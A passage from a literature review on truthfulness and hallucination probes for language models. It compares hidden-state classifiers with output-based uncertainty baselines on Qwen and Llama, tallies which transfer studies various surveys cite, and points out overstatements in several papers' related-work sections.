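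| What the classifier receives | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| The same, plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| The same, plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |

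Hidden states add 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen on the two open-ended datasets, and less than 0.01 everywhere else in the table. This agrees with Li, Ma and Wang's finding that hidden states add little to an output baseline trained on the same labels. The baseline here needs 20 extra answers to each question, so a probe that performed almost as well in a single pass could still be the better choice in practice.

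For Qwen, hidden states helped most with errors the model made confidently. This result supports the usual argument for probes better than a single striking example does, although it comes from one model.

Another part of the experiment concerns Belinkov's question about use. The model's last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token. Liang and colleagues split the hidden state into strong directions, which affect these scores a lot, and weak directions, which hardly affect them. A probe that used only the weak directions predicted correctness well. Adding them to the strong directions improved the prediction very little, so the two parts mostly carry the same information about correctness. A probe can therefore succeed by using directions that have almost no direct effect on the output.

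Other uncertainty reviews are less careful. In a passage on probes, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes and several detectors that work before or during generation. The passage ends by suggesting that internal states can carry information about reliability that the outputs don't express. It cites Orgad and colleagues for showing that hidden states reveal the type of error, but doesn't mention their finding that probes moved to a new dataset rarely beat a simple output-level method.

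### Related-work sections as short surveys

Research papers usually summarize earlier work in a page or less, and three papers from 2026 do this well for truthfulness probes.

Ying and colleagues present the literature as a dispute between studies that find a general truth direction and studies in which probes fail to transfer. They also cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues, in which probes tracked the answer a model had been instructed to give rather than the true one.

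Poulis and colleagues separate studies of whether a supplied statement is true from studies of whether the model's own answer is correct. Most of the hallucination surveys don't make this distinction. Poulis and colleagues also include work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could change the probe's output for that statement.

Bhandari and colleagues give three possible reasons why probes transfer poorly: the labels correlate with surface features, the probes are too simple, or models have no general signal of correctness. They name four kinds of misleading clue, citing a source for each: answer length, hints in the question, accidental correlations in the dataset, and passages that contain the answer.

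The comparison between these sections and the surveys uses a fixed list of ten papers. Three introduced probing methods: those by Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark. Six deal with transfer: *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and the papers by Levinstein and Herrmann, Bürger and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues, Azizian and colleagues, and Dubanowska and colleagues. The tenth, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, is mainly about what probes measure. The counts below cover only the passages that discuss probes or hidden-state detectors.

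| Review | Methods (of 3) | Transfer (of 6) | *Challenges* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (hallucination) | 2 | 1 | No |
| Alansari and Luqman (hallucination) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Lamba and colleagues (hallucination) | 1 | 0 | No |
| Li, Yang and colleagues (honesty) | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues (uncertainty) | 2 | 0 | No |
| Ying and colleagues (research paper) | 3 | 5 | No |
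| Poulis and colleagues (research paper) | 3 | 5 | No |
| Bhandari and colleagues (research paper) | 3 | 5 | No |

A list with so many transfer papers favours authors writing about transfer. The honesty survey is also at a disadvantage because three of the four transfer papers it lacks came out after it. Even so, the three research papers together mention all six transfer studies in a few paragraphs, while the three hallucination surveys together mention only one. The current versions of two of those surveys date from 2026, so age doesn't fully explain the gap.

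The three research papers handle the conceptual dispute no better than Huang and colleagues do. All three cite Levinstein and Herrmann on probes' failure to transfer, but none of the relevant sections mentions the pair's argument that labelled data can't settle whether a probe detects truth.

There is little sign that probe researchers learn about probes from hallucination surveys. Bhandari and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues in their opening sentence to define hallucination, but their review of probes relies on the original papers.

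#### Errors in the summaries

Authors use related-work sections to make room for their own contribution, which affects how they describe earlier results. Ying and colleagues say that truth directions are "nearly orthogonal" across tasks, repeating the exaggeration in Azizian and colleagues' title. They also say that training on more than 40 datasets gives robust generalization, a generous description of about 70% accuracy on new tasks. Both statements make the contradiction that their hypothesis is meant to resolve seem larger. Bhandari and colleagues say their results rule out the idea that models lack a general signal of correctness, but their evidence comes only from question answering, so it can't show that the signal extends to summaries or mathematics.

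*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026), which proposes a detector based on attention, is a weaker example. Van Dijk warns that hidden-state probes often struggle to generalize across tasks and datasets, but cites no source. He names LapEigvals and *INSIDE* as examples of probes trained on hidden states, but LapEigvals uses attention maps and *INSIDE* trains no classifier. The main results for the attention detector come from training and testing within each dataset, so they don't show whether using attention avoids the generalization problem.

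### Which review suits which reader

Liang and colleagues' paper is the most useful for someone choosing a detector, because it lists the access and labels each method needs and compares hidden states with the output on the same questions. The next step is to check how the chosen probe did on new data, and the introduction and related work in Bhandari and colleagues' paper are a quick place to start.

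Someone building a probe needs Belinkov's controls and Bhandari and colleagues' list of misleading clues, but neither covers how to compare the probe with output-level detectors. Bhandari and colleagues compare their probe mainly with other probes, and Poulis and colleagues compare probes across layers, tasks and prompts. These comparisons are reasonable for research on what models represent, but a builder could follow all of this advice and still have a probe that does no better than token probabilities.

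The honesty survey is the best of these for a newcomer who wants one readable overview, provided they treat its conclusion about self-knowledge as an open question. It covers token probabilities, direct questions, repeated sampling and probes in a single chapter, and includes the warning about transfer. Its main gap is work published since September 2024, which includes most of the transfer studies.

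These reviews contain little about whether a probe shows what a model believes. Belinkov separates information that a probe can find from information that the model uses, but even information the model uses needn't be a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's papers are still the place to start on this question.
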